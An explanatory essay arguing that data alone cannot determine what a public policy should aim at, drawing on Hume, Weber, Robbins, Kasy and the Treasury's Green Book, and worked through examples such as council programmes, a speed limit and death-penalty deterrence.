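# Why data alone cannot settle what a public policy should aim at

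## What it means for a policy to optimise something

A public policy is a course of action that a government adopts to change something about the lives of the people it governs. Governments use data such as trials, surveys, tax records and cost forecasts to help them choose policies. To optimise is to pick the available option that does best by some standard, so an official who calls a policy optimal is relying on such a standard. Data can show how each option does by that standard, but philosophers and economists have long debated whether data can also determine what the standard should be.

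Suppose a city can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A gives 10,000 households that earn £40,000 a year a benefit worth £300 each, such as cheaper heating, for a total of £3 million. Programme B gives 4,000 households that earn £10,000 a year a benefit worth £500 each, for a total of £2 million. The figures are correct and everyone on the council accepts them, but the council still splits. Councillors who want the largest total gain vote for A, and those who want the most for the poorest households vote for B. A better survey would not change the vote, because the councillors disagree about what the policy should optimise.

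The same figures yield a score on other standards too:

| Standard | Programme A | Programme B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | £3 million | £2 million | A |
| Gain to households earning £10,000 | £0 | £2 million | B |
| Number of households that gain | 10,000 | 4,000 | A |
| Gain as a share of the household's income | 0.75% | 5% | B |

A councillor could reasonably defend any of these rows in public, but the figures alone don't determine which one to use.

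### The parts of a policy choice

In *No Data in the Void* (2019), the economist Maximilian Kasy sets out what anyone needs before a policy choice has an answer: an objective function, a set of options, evidence, and assumptions that connect the evidence to outcomes. This framework comes from statistical decision theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with acting on uncertain data.

An objective function is a rule that scores every possible outcome so that a decision-maker can rank options. Each row of the table is a very simple objective function. Choosing one involves value judgements, meaning judgements that something is good, bad, fair, or more important than something else. The councillor who adds up all the gains has judged that a pound counts the same whoever receives it. That is as much a value judgement as the other camp's concern for the poor, though it is easier to miss because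 the arithmetic is simpler. Kasy holds that evidence by itself has no bearing on which objective function to choose. This claim has roots in David Hume's separation of "is" from "ought", and some philosophers reject it.

Which policy is best depends on which options are considered. Suppose a council officer proposes programme C, which for the same money would bring £800 to each of the 4,000 poor households, £3.2 million in all. C beats A on total gain and beats B on gain to the poorest, so both camps vote for it without changing their values. A council that had asked its staff to study only A and B would not have found this out. Kasy sees a similar narrowing in development economics, where researchers have enthusiastically adopted randomised field experiments. Such experiments suit deworming pills, bed-nets and school books, but not import substitution (replacing foreign goods with home-made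 ones) or the other large questions that once occupied the field. If people debate only what researchers can credibly test, they exclude those policies before anyone has argued against them.

Using evidence also requires assumptions. The council in the example had settled figures, but few real councils do. Kasy's own example is a rise in the minimum wage, where researchers use data from earlier rises to estimate the unknown effect on employment. Those data help only if researchers can separate the effect of the earlier rises from everything else happening at the time, if the new rise will work much as the old ones did, and if the estimate is precise enough to act on. No study of the past can guarantee that the new rise will resemble the old ones, so somebody has to assume it, with better or worse reasons. The decision-maker also needs a starting view of how probable each possibility is or,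 if the plan is to guard against the worst case, a list of the cases to guard against.

With all of this in place, the choice becomes what Kasy calls "a reasonably straightforward math problem". In the most common version, the council works out for each option *a* the sum

Σ p(s) × W(a, s)

and picks the option with the highest result. Here *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability in the light of the evidence, and W(a, s) is the score that the objective function gives to the outcome of option *a* in that state. Without W there is nothing to add up, without a list of options there is nothing to compare, and without the probabilities there is no way to combine a good outcome in one state with a bad one in another.

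How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on what the council is trying to achieve. Suppose the council has agreed to maximise total gain but has begun to doubt the £300 figure for programme A, which comes from a pilot in another city. Either the benefit carries over in full and A yields £3 million, or half of it does and A yields £1.5 million. Programme B yields £2 million for certain. If the two possibilities are equally likely, A's expected gain is £2.25 million, which is higher than B's, and it stays higher as long as the chance of a full carry-over is above one in three. A second pilot might change the council's choice by moving its estimate of that chance across the threshold. A more cautious council, which judges each option by its worst case, would compare £1.5 million with £2 million and choose B. If the objective were instead gain for the poorest households, A would score zero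 whether or not the benefit carried over in full, and a second pilot would be a waste of money.

How researchers should collect evidence also depends on their aim. The usual randomised trial splits people evenly between a treatment group and a control group, which makes sense for an experimenter who wants a precise estimate of the treatment's average effect. Kasy argues that an experimenter who wants to find the best of several policies does better to run the trial in rounds and assign more of the later participants to the options that did well early on, since precision about a clearly inferior option is of no use. An experimenter who cares most about the participants themselves should shift them towards those options even faster. Kasy and several colleagues did this in an experiment on job-search help for refugees in Jordan.

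People often leave the objective function unstated and then mistake a verdict on the policy for an empirical finding. Kasy's example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American credit that tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. After its expansion in the 1990s, researchers found that it had moved money to the working poor and led people to work more, and most commentators called it a success. Kasy argues that a utilitarian, who judges policies by total wellbeing, would count the extra subsidised work as a loss and prefer an unconditional income. Kasy concludes that the extra work counts as a benefit only if one distinguishes a deserving poor who work from an undeserving poor who do not. That is probably too strong, since someone might value employment for the independence it brings or for its effect on children. But these are also value judgements, and they are not part of the estimate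 of hours worked.

### Aims, metrics and constraints

An aim, which philosophers usually call an "end", is what a government wants a policy to bring about for its own sake. A metric is a quantity that somebody measures and reports. Many aims are hard to measure directly, so governments use proxies, which are metrics that stand in for those aims. A target is a level of a metric that officials are rewarded for reaching or blamed for missing.

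Education policy shows how an aim differs from the measures used to pursue it. A ministry's aim is for children to receive a good education. It measures how much pupils improve on standardised tests and uses that metric as a proxy. If it then pays teachers more when scores rise by a set amount, that amount is a target. The proxy is reasonable, since Kasy notes that these improvements appear to go along with how pupils fare in the long run. But teachers divide their effort among many tasks, and paying for one draws effort away from others, such as encouraging curiosity or teaching children to speak well. An objective function that scores policies by test results can therefore rank them differently from one that scores them by education, even if the two rankings agreed before pay depended on test scores.

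Some things that matter in a policy can be treated as constraints, which rule out options before any scoring begins. Suppose the cheapest way to find the households for programme B is to search people's bank records without their consent. The council could treat privacy as one more aim, give it some weight in the objective function, and go ahead if the gain to poor households is large enough. Or it could treat privacy as a right that acts as a constraint, which would rule out the search however large the gain. Many people hold an intermediate view, on which a right gives way only when the stakes are enormous. Deciding whether privacy belongs in the objective function or among the constraints is a value judgement, and it can change the result as much as any of the figures.

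### The Treasury's Green Book

Officials have a standard procedure for much of this, called appraisal, which compares the expected costs and benefits of policy options before a decision. The British government's manual for it is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). Departments and arm's-length bodies must follow the manual when they propose significant public spending, and officials should use it for new regulations too. Officials first state why the government should act and what its objectives are. They then list many ways to meet those objectives, cut the list to about five, and estimate the costs and benefits of each, in pounds where they can. One common summary is the benefit-cost ratio, the present value of an option's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. A present value is what a future sum is worth today, after a reduction for the wait. The city's two programmes cost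 the same, so A's ratio is one and a half times B's.

A has the higher ratio, but the choice between the programmes also depends heavily on how the city words its objective. HM Treasury tells officials to drop any option that fails to meet the proposal's objectives before they do the detailed costing. If the city's objective is to relieve hardship among households on £10,000, officials will drop A at the long list, despite its extra million. If the objective is to cut household bills across the city, both programmes may reach the shortlist, where A's higher ratio counts in its favour, although the Treasury also forbids officials to judge value for money by the ratio alone.

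The wording of a policy's objectives comes from outside the Green Book, which, in HM Treasury's description, "does not set these objectives or make policy decisions". Officials are supposed to learn what politicians want and help them get it. Some of what the Treasury calls "objectives" are close to aims, such as better health in a particular population, while others are outputs, such as a new piece of infrastructure, which few people want for its own sake. All of them must be specific and measurable, so they involve a metric from the start.

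The procedure also includes constraints. HM Treasury lists legal requirements and ethical standards among the considerations that can rule an option out. Its treatment of greenhouse gases shows that officials can choose whether to treat a concern as an objective, a constraint or a cost. If a project is meant to support a solar farm, lower emissions are part of its purpose. If a refurbishment is required to cut emissions by 25%, any design that falls short is ruled out. Emissions can also be counted as a cost in pounds, and only then can a large enough benefit outweigh them.

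Politicians choose the aims and officials compare the means, but the manual also contains numbers for how much people and future years count. Its calculations normally cover residents of the United Kingdom and leave out almost everyone else. The February 2026 edition gives a formula for welfare weights, with an exponent of 1.3, under which a pound counts for more when it goes to a poorer group. The manual also includes a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which officials reduce future costs and benefits. The government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in autumn 2026 (University of York, 2026). HM Treasury updated the manual for the new approach to discounting that October, but kept the sentence about not setting objectives.

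Numbers like these can reverse a ranking. HM Treasury presents the exponent of 1.3 as an empirical estimate, drawn from a review of international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses its value as people grow richer. But the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom wrote in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, that present values reflect "HM Treasury's single best view of what constitutes social welfare", which sounds much like an objective function. They put the plausible range for the exponent at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. Ministers still decide what each proposal is for, and officials who use the weights must show the unweighted figures beside them. But no department can discount a benefit as the Green Book prescribes without adopting somebody's view of how much the future matters.

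### The thesis

Good policy needs data, but it also needs a premise about value, because data alone cannot rank outcomes. This holds even for programme C, which both camps on the council supported. Each camp started from its own premise, and the two premises happened to lead to the same choice.

The thesis conflicts with one view of evidence-based policy, the broad international movement to improve policymaking through research. Its most ardent advocates, as Schneider et al. (2025) describe them, think that policy made without evidence must rest on "some unedifying motivation" such as self-interest, ideology or ignorance. Yet both camps of councillors have used all the available evidence and gone beyond it, and it would be unfair to call either camp's motive unedifying. Some politicians make a related promise to offer policies free of ideology, as the Independent Group, British MPs who had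 left their parties, did in 2019. Prospect's *The incoherence of evidence based policy making* shows why that promise fails, using the example of tax. Economists can estimate how much various tax changes would raise, but whether to prioritise lower spending or less inequality remains a political judgement.

Evidence can change which policies a person supports, even though it cannot settle what those policies should aim at. Economists long believed, on theoretical grounds, that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, but the many studies that followed David Card and Alan Krueger's in 1994 found no evidence of this at the levels usual in the United States. Kasy counts this as a case of facts defeating dogma. Someone who had opposed the minimum wage purely for the sake of the low-paid would have had a reason to reconsider without any change in values. The Prospect article, though scornful of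 the slogan, argues that prisons and drugs policy would be much better if governments listened to experts more.

The thesis also does not make values arbitrary. People give reasons for their aims and sometimes abandon an aim when the reasons for it fail. An aim can conflict with others that the same person holds, or rest on a false belief about the world. Kasy wants economists to side openly with those who are worse off. The framework would work equally well with an objective function that favoured the rich, so Kasy has to defend this position by moral argument, and other people can answer with moral arguments of their own.

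Measurement itself is not the problem. A council that refused on principle to measure its programmes would not know that B's households earn a quarter of what A's do, and the councillors who care most about the poor would need that figure most.

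## The argument that facts alone cannot supply an aim, and its critics

The standard argument starts from a paragraph Hume published in 1740, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of book 3 of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He complains that other moralists begin by proving that God exists or observing how people behave, using "is" and "is not", and then, without warning, use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Since the new word "expresses some new relation or affirmation", Hume thinks they should explain how anyone could deduce it from statements of such a different kind.

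Politicians often make the same jump:

1. The tax cut would raise national output by 1%.
2. Therefore the government ought to enact the tax cut.

A voter could accept the forecast and reject the recommendation without any contradiction. The argument becomes valid only when somebody adds a premise:

1. The tax cut would raise national output by 1%.
2. The government ought to enact any measure that raises national output.
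3. Therefore the government ought to enact the tax cut.

The added premise is a value judgement, and it looks false. It implies that the government should abolish weekends if that raised output. Supporters of the cut would presumably adopt a more careful premise, such as that the government ought to enact a measure when the extra output is worth more than what people lose by it. Suppose the cut adds £20 billion to output, and the government pays for it by closing services worth £15 billion to the people who use them. The careful premise supports the cut if a pound counts the same whoever has it. But if the users are mostly poor and a pound counts double for them, the loss is £30 billion and the premise supports keeping the services.

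Adding facts does not help. A supporter might say that higher output makes people happier, or that most voters want the cut. But the first claim supports the cut only if governments ought to make people happier, and the second only if they ought to do what most voters want.

Hume also had a theory of where the missing premise comes from. He argued that an observer who examines a wilful murder finds "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts", but no further fact that is the murder's wickedness. The observer finds the wickedness only by looking inward, at a feeling of disapproval. Hume concluded that moral distinctions come from sentiment and that reason alone cannot draw them. A reader can accept the paragraph about "ought" without accepting this theory. Charles Pigden's *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989) treats that paragraph as an afterthought, largely independent of the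 rest, and reads it as making the logical point that a valid argument cannot have in its conclusion what its premises lack.

### Weber and Robbins on ends

Social scientists took up the point when they began to advise governments. Max Weber wrote *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) as a new co-editor of a German journal that had always published criticism of legislation alongside research. The editors wanted to explain in what sense the criticism could be scientific. Weber argued that scholars can work out which means would achieve a given end, what else those means would bring about, and how pursuing the end would harm other values. The person who has to act chooses among the values. "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", he wrote, only what he can do and sometimes what he really wants.

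Weber explained that people miss this because, on matters such as factory inspection or poor relief, nearly everyone seems to have the same aim, so only the technical question of means appears open. The agreement disappears as the questions get broader. He also thought that a compromise is no more scientific than the positions on either side of it, and not truer "even by a hair's breadth". If the council in the earlier example splits its money equally between programmes A and B, that may be a sensible way to end the quarrel, but the councillors did not derive the split from the figures.

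Weber wanted scholars to mark the point where they stop analysing and start advocating, but he did not ask them to keep their politics to themselves. Sociologists now widely reject his ideal of a value-neutral social science, although Hammersley (2017) defends it as mostly sound and attributes most of the rejection to misconceptions.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, made the same distinction in economics, which he called "neutral as between ends". A policy can be uneconomical if it uses more resources than it needs to, but the end itself can't be. If the aim of a tariff on imported wheat is to give consumers as much as possible of what they want to buy, Robbins was happy to call it uneconomical. If the aim is to keep the country fed in a war, making consumers poorer is not enough to condemn it. Robbins was also certain that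 minimum wages cause unemployment, but he said that a society that thought ending very low pay was worth the lost jobs would be making no economic mistake. The studies that followed Card and Krueger's have undermined his certainty about the jobs, but his point about ends doesn't depend on it.

Robbins was responding to an argument common among English economists. They held that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction and is therefore "economically justified". Robbins doubted that anyone could compare different people's satisfaction by observation, and economists still disagree about whether this is possible. He added that even if someone measured total satisfaction and found that it had risen, whether anyone ought to raise it would remain an open question.

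### Prior's counterexample

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who had defended Hume's point in an earlier book, published several arguments that seem to refute it. In the best known, he starts from a plain fact:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

If a statement is true, it remains true when another statement is joined to it with "or". The added statement can contain an "ought", so a conclusion containing an "ought" can validly follow from a fact.

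Prior's argument allows for the objection that "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is too odd to count as a moral statement. If it isn't one, it can serve as a non-moral premise alongside a second factual premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is clearly a moral statement. So there seems to be a valid argument from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion whether or not the "or" sentence is classed as moral.

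Pigden's repair starts with a parallel example. The fact that tea-drinking is common in England also implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. This conclusion tells us nothing about hedgehogs, because the words after "or" could be replaced with any others of the same grammatical type and it would still follow. Pigden says that such words occur "vacuously", and proves that in standard logic a predicate (a word or phrase like "is a hedgehog" or "ought to be shot") can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it is already in the premises.

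To prove this, suppose that "ought to be shot" occurs only in the conclusion, and that replacing it with some other predicate would make the argument invalid. Then in some possible situation the premises are true and the new conclusion is false. Now let "ought to be shot" mean whatever the replacement means. The premises don't contain the phrase, so they are still true in that situation, but the original conclusion is now false. So the original argument was not valid.

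This also answers Prior's follow-up. Pigden's rule is about where words occur in an argument, so it does not require sorting sentences into moral and non-moral ones. In the argument whose conclusion is that New Zealanders ought to be shot, "ought" already appears in the "or" premise. No one could reach that conclusion from the facts alone, because the only factual ground for the "or" premise was that tea-drinking is common, and the next step requires denying that.

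Prior's trick, applied to the tax cut, yields "either the tax cut would raise output or the government ought to enact it". A minister who believes the forecast can accept this and still not know what to do, because the forecast equally implies the same sentence with "reject" in place of "enact".

The repair may fail if "ought" is a logical word, like "not", with its own rules of inference, as some logicians hold. Such rules could allow a conclusion to contain "ought" when no premise does. Pigden thinks these rules are bad, since one of them would give people a duty to keep it true that it is either raining or not raining. *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* adds proofs of two further readings of Hume's principle. But Pigden also describes the result as "demonstrable but unexciting". That seems right, because the same result holds for the word "hedgehog", and it doesn't show that claims about hedgehogs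 are a matter of taste.

### If goodness is a natural property

Ethical naturalists can grant all this and still think that scientists, in a broad sense, could discover what is good. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though no one could have deduced this from the meaning of "water". Goodness might turn out to be some natural property in the same way.

Richard Boyd, in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to sustain one another. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), started with what is good for a single person, which he took to be what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so a Lonnie who knew this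 would want the real one to choose clear fluids. Railton extended this account to what is morally right by asking what people would approve of if they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Researchers can gather evidence about human needs and about what people would want or approve of under these conditions.

If either of them is right, value judgements are themselves a kind of factual claim, so the thesis must be limited to data described without evaluative words. To get from such data to an aim, Boyd still needs the premise that goodness *is* the cluster of things that satisfy human needs, and Pigden notes that a premise like this counts as a moral one. Naturalism therefore offers a premise that would connect the data to an aim, but the aim still does not follow logically from the data alone.

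Showing that "good" refers to a particular natural property is harder than showing what water is, because chemists had agreed on which liquid they wanted to explain before they analysed it. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined another planet whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" to guide their conduct, much as people on Earth do, but whose use of the words follows a different natural property. If "good" worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things, yet most people think they would be disagreeing about what is good. A naturalist of Boyd's kind can reply that a moral theory, like any other theory, earns support by fitting with everything else there is reason to believe. But "everything else" includes many moral beliefs, so this method does not derive aims from data alone.

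Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular writer, argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If the word "bad" means anything, he argues, that world is bad, and any step away from it is an improvement. He adds that suffering and wellbeing depend on brains and their surroundings, so scientists can study which steps are improvements. Critics object that this assumes wellbeing is what matters. Harris replies that doctors likewise assume health matters, and people still consider medicine scientific.

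The comparison with medicine is fair, but it supports the argument that facts alone cannot supply an aim. Doctors rely on a premise about value, which causes no trouble because almost everyone accepts it, but that agreement does not make it a finding. Ryan Born made much the same objection in the essay that won Harris's public contest for the best essay against the book, and Robbins had made it about satisfaction in 1932.

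The premise also gives a council little help in choosing between policies. Suppose scientists could measure wellbeing perfectly on a scale from 0 to 10. One policy would raise 1,000 people from 7 to 8, which adds 1,000 points. Another would raise 400 people from 2 to 4, which adds 800. Both policies move away from the worst possible world, and Harris's science would provide every number in the comparison. The council would still have to decide whether it wants the larger total or the larger gain for people who are badly off.

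### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Hume's complaint depends on people being able to tell their descriptions from their evaluations. Hilary Putnam denied that they always can in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), a book in which Robbins is one of the main targets. When a historian calls a king cruel, readers learn both something about what the king did and that it was bad. Philosophers call concepts like this "thick". Putnam argued that "cruel" cannot be split into a neutral description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate mark of disapproval, because a speaker has to grasp what is bad about cruel acts to know which acts the word covers. He pointed out that surgeons caused great suffering before there were anaesthetics, but they were not usually cruel.

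"Poor" is similar, though less obviously so. In ordinary use, the word already implies that being poor is bad. A statistician can instead define it purely descriptively, as having less than 60% of the median income, but then nothing follows about what to do until someone adds that living below that line is bad.

Putnam's argument does weaken the view that researchers supply neutral facts and politicians then add values. "The workhouses were cruel to the people in them" can be true, well supported and a reason to close the workhouses. But the word "cruel" still carries a value judgement, and people can refuse to use it. The reformers behind England's Poor Law of 1834 made workhouses harsh on purpose, so that only the desperate would enter. A defender of that law could accept every measurement of the diet and the hours of labour and still call the workhouses "strict" instead of "cruel", and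 more measurements would not settle the disagreement.

In *Value-Added Science*, Anna Alexandrova calls the statement that happiness can get in the way of wellbeing a "mixed claim", meaning that it has a factual part and a value judgement. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could always separate the two and assert only the factual part, as a conditional such as "if wellbeing means functioning well over a lifetime, then happiness can get in its way". Alexandrova thinks this is unworkable, because researchers on wellbeing face choices about value at every turn, even over what counts as serious reflection when people answer a survey. She may well be right. If so, data free of value judgements are scarcer than Weber and Robbins supposed, but that does not help anyone derive an aim from such data.

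### Learning from experience that an aim is bad

John Dewey's objection comes closest to succeeding. Dewey, the American pragmatist, was a naturalist about morals like Hume, but as Jennifer Welchman notes, he thought that people can verify value judgements by acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sums up the content of such a judgement, roughly, as "try it, you'll like it", and people who try it often find that they don't like it.

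Dewey also thought that people revise their ends while they look for means. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end and her balance is bad, so she could fall and be seriously hurt. By the time she has worked out how to get across, the lake no longer seems worth it. Weber and Robbins also wanted people to weigh what they would have to give up for an end before committing to it. Dewey went further and held that nobody has a complete idea of an end before finding out what it takes to achieve it.

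The obvious reply is that she gave up the lake because she cared about not getting hurt, and no fact about the log gave her that concern. Dewey conceded that deliberation always stops at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that whatever a person holds dear on one occasion may be appraised on another.

Elizabeth Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that facts can be evidence for a value judgement even if Hume was right that no statement of fact entails one. Scientific theories are in the same position, since they always go beyond the observations that support them. Anderson argues that people's emotional experiences are evidence for value judgements.

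Anderson's example is Diane, who goes into politics expecting to love it. The backbiting wears her down, the fundraising makes her feel compromised, and even her victories feel hollow. Anderson gives three reasons for counting these feelings as evidence. They represent Diane's life as being a certain way. They are independent of what she wanted and believed beforehand, since otherwise they could not have surprised her. And they can be mistaken. An ally might persuade Diane that a bill she thinks of as an empty gesture changed the whole debate, which would give her reason to feel better about it. Disillusionment like Diane's happened on a large scale in Eastern Europe, where millions of committed Communists lost their faith when they found out what life under Communism was like. It would be hard to say what disillusionment is if nothing could count as evidence against an aim.

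Anderson's argument should change how people defend the thesis. They can't rely on the claim that data cannot *prove* an aim, since data can't prove a theory in physics either. It remains true that Diane's misery counts against her career only given some view about how misery bears on what is worth doing. Anderson thinks we would be crazy not to hold such a view, and physicists too need assumptions about how their evidence bears on their theories. But physicists on opposite sides usually share those assumptions, while the councillors who split over programmes A and B do not. Suppose the city funds A, and a year later researchers find 10,000 households pleased with their cheaper heating and 4,000 poor households still cold, as both camps predicted. Some councillors may be shaken when they meet the cold households, and Anderson would say, plausibly, that they have learned something, but others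 will feel sorry and still stand by their vote.

Public policy raises a further problem. Diane lived the career she chose, but the people who choose a policy seldom live with it themselves. Someone has to gather the experiences of many people and, where they conflict, decide how much each should count. Even so, a government that never asks people what it is like to live under its policies ignores some of the best evidence it could have about its aims.

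### Three claims that people run together

Much of the heat in this debate comes from a failure to keep these apart:

- Data cannot settle what to aim at.
- Reasoning cannot settle what to aim at.
- No aim is better than any other.

The thesis is only about data, so someone could accept it and still think that moral argument settles a great deal. Suppose a councillor backs programme A, believing that the largest total gain should win, but last month voted for free school meals over a road scheme with a larger total gain. A colleague who points this out adds no new estimate, but the councillor now has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change position on one of them. People sometimes change their aims this way, by reasoning from values they already hold.

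Robbins slid from the claim that data cannot settle disagreements about ends to the claim that reasoning cannot settle them either. If people disagree about ends, he wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation, and doubted that it could ever agree on whether charging interest is wrong. He was probably right about the committee, but theologians and lawyers argued about interest for centuries, and Christian churches that once condemned it came to accept it, though commerce no doubt had as much to do with that as argument. Weber was more careful, holding that scholars could test whether a person's aims are consistent and identify the ultimate standards behind them, but that whether those standards are valid is "a matter of faith". Hume also went beyond the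 claim about data, since he denied that reason alone could draw moral distinctions. Each of these views about reasoning needs its own defence.

Someone can consistently accept that data alone cannot supply an aim and still hold that some aims are better than others. Data cannot establish every truth. No survey could have shown, for example, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Moral realists, who think that some moral statements are true whatever anyone believes, can say something similar about aims. They can say that ending slavery was a better aim than preserving it, and that no amount of data would have shown this to someone who had no moral premise to combine with the data. Ralph Cudworth, whom Pigden credits with being perhaps the first to see the point about logic, was a rationalist who believed in moral truths that hold for everyone. Thomas Reid, another realist, eagerly took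 up Hume's version. Boyd and Railton can also accept the claim about data, because each can supply a moral premise.

No aim follows from the fact that ideals differ between societies and change over time either, though relativists sometimes argue from it. An official who concludes from this fact that the state must treat all aims as equal is adopting equal treatment as an aim.

### How facts can count for or against an aim

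Even on Weber's and Robbins's strict view, facts have a large role. They can show, for example, that an aim is out of reach. Suppose a city resolves to have no road deaths next year, and its engineers show that they could not rebuild the dangerous junctions in time. The resolution is then pointless as it stands. This conclusion also needs the premise that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Few people would dispute that premise, although Pigden identifies Luther as an exception. Luther held that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary, but that some of those acts are still forbidden. The city also has no reason to stop caring about road deaths. Sweden has had zero road deaths and serious injuries as its long-term aim since 1997, without expecting to reach it in any particular year.

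Even when an aim is achievable, pursuing it means giving up other things people value. Weber thought that working out this "cost" was one of the most useful things a scholar could do. Suppose an economist finds that the wheat tariff would add £60 a year to a typical household's food bill. Voters who want the country to be safe in a war, but have never considered what that safety is worth to them, would then have to do so, and some would decide that it isn't worth £60 a year.

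Two aims may also turn out to be incompatible. Robbins, writing soon after Britain left the gold standard, gave the example of wanting both stable prices at home and a stable exchange rate. Suppose a basket of goods costs £100 in Britain and $200 in America, and the pound buys $2. American prices then rise by 5%, so the American basket costs $210. If British prices stay the same, the pound has to rise to $2.10 for the two baskets to cost the same again. If the pound stays at $2, trade will tend to push the price of the British basket up to £105. A government that promises both will break one of its promises. Economists can prove this, but they can't say which promise it should keep. Robbins thought that many of the troubles of his time came from this kind of confusion rather than deep disagreement over aims, since the same people wanted cheap goods as consumers and protection from competition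 as producers.

Finally, people may hold an aim because of a false belief. Hume himself allowed for this. A man wants a fruit because it looks delicious. When he learns that it tastes foul, he stops wanting it, though nobody has argued with his values. People can abandon public aims in the same way. Some want the state to discourage divorce because they believe it leaves those who divorce worse off. Anderson discusses a study of divorcing families by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, *Separating Together* (1997), in which 70% of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many acknowledged having less money but were pleased with the change in their finances because they now controlled what they had.

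The study is limited because more mothers than fathers agreed to take part, and because Stewart's team thought it virtually impossible to separate the effects of a divorce from those of the troubles that led to it. Still, someone who opposed divorce only for the sake of the women involved would have to take these answers seriously, while someone who opposed it because a marriage vow is a promise before God could accept every one of them and remain opposed.

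## How to tell a dispute about facts from a dispute about aims

Some people would change their minds about divorce law if they learned how divorced women fare, and others would not. It is worth finding out which kind of dispute a government faces before it pays for more research. Three steps usually show this:

1. Write down what each side expects the policy to do.
2. Ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same forecast. Try this with each side's forecast in turn.
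3. Ask each side what result would change its mind.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to cut its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Supporters expect the change to prevent ten serious injuries a year, and opponents expect it to prevent two. Asked what result would change their minds, supporters say they would drop the plan if it prevented less than one injury a year, and opponents say they would back it if it prevented at least five. So they disagree partly about what the lower limit would do and partly about how many injuries it must prevent to justify slower journeys. A trial that found it prevented ten a year would end the argument, as would a trial that found it prevented none. If the trial found three, the two sides would still disagree about whether preventing three injuries a year is worth slower journeys, and further trials would waste money unless people doubted that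 figure.

Each side should answer the third question before the results arrive, because it is easy to find fault with an unwelcome study. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both reported firmer views afterwards. In *Broken Experimentation, Sham Evidence-Based Policy*, the law professor Kristen Underhill similarly suggests that government officials commit in advance to how an evaluation's results will affect a policy.

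### What a deterrence figure could settle

The death penalty is a good test of the procedure, because Americans have argued for decades about whether executions deter murder. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed the studies published since 1976, when the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume. Some researchers had found that executions save many lives, some that they lead to more murders, and some that they make no difference. The report concluded that the research was "not informative about whether capital punishment decreases, increases, or has no effect" on homicide, and that nobody should use it to judge the policy.

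The committee had several reasons. The studies needed to test whether execution deters murder more than a long prison sentence does, but none accounted for the severity of prison sentences for murder. States that execute more people may also imprison murderers for longer, so researchers could mistake the effect of prison for that of execution. Researchers also had to make assumptions about how potential murderers see the risk of execution. American courts sentenced 8,115 people to death between 1973 and 2009, and 1,188 of them, about 15%, had been executed by the end of 2009. Researchers disagree about how to calculate the risk from such figures, and the committee doubted that potential murderers could calculate it at all. Many researchers also assumed that an execution has the same effect in every state and every year, which the committee did not find credible.

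The committee stressed that this lack of evidence favours neither side. But suppose that a much better study one day finds how many murders each execution prevents, compared with life imprisonment. Suppose also that 4% of the people executed are innocent. How large the effect would have to be depends on what a person values:

| View | Supports the death penalty if each execution prevents |
|---|---|
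| Only innocent lives count, and they count equally | more than 0.04 murders |
| Only innocent lives count, but it is ten times worse for the state to kill an innocent person than to fail to prevent a murder | more than 0.4 murders |
| All lives count equally, including the murderer's | more than 1 murder |
| Justice requires that murderers die | any number, even zero |
| The state must never kill a prisoner | no number is enough |

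If the study found 0.2, people with the first view would support executions and people with the second and third would oppose them, though all three groups care about deterrence and accept the result. People with the last two views would not need the study to decide. The National Research Council noted that some supporters of the death penalty see death as the only fitting response to especially heinous crimes, and that some opponents think the sanctity of life rules out killing by the state.

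Polls suggest that evidence about deterrence would not change many Americans' views on the death penalty. When Gallup asked supporters in 2001 why they favoured it, 48% gave answers such as "an eye for an eye" and only 10% mentioned deterrence. In 1999, 55% of Americans told Gallup they would still favour the death penalty if it were shown not to deter murder. About 70% favoured it at the time, so perhaps 15 in every 100 Americans thought such a finding would change their minds. This is weak evidence, since people often can't predict how they would react, but trends in opinion suggest the same thing. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reported that belief in deterrence fell from about 60% in 1990 to 45% in 1997, while support for the death penalty barely changed.

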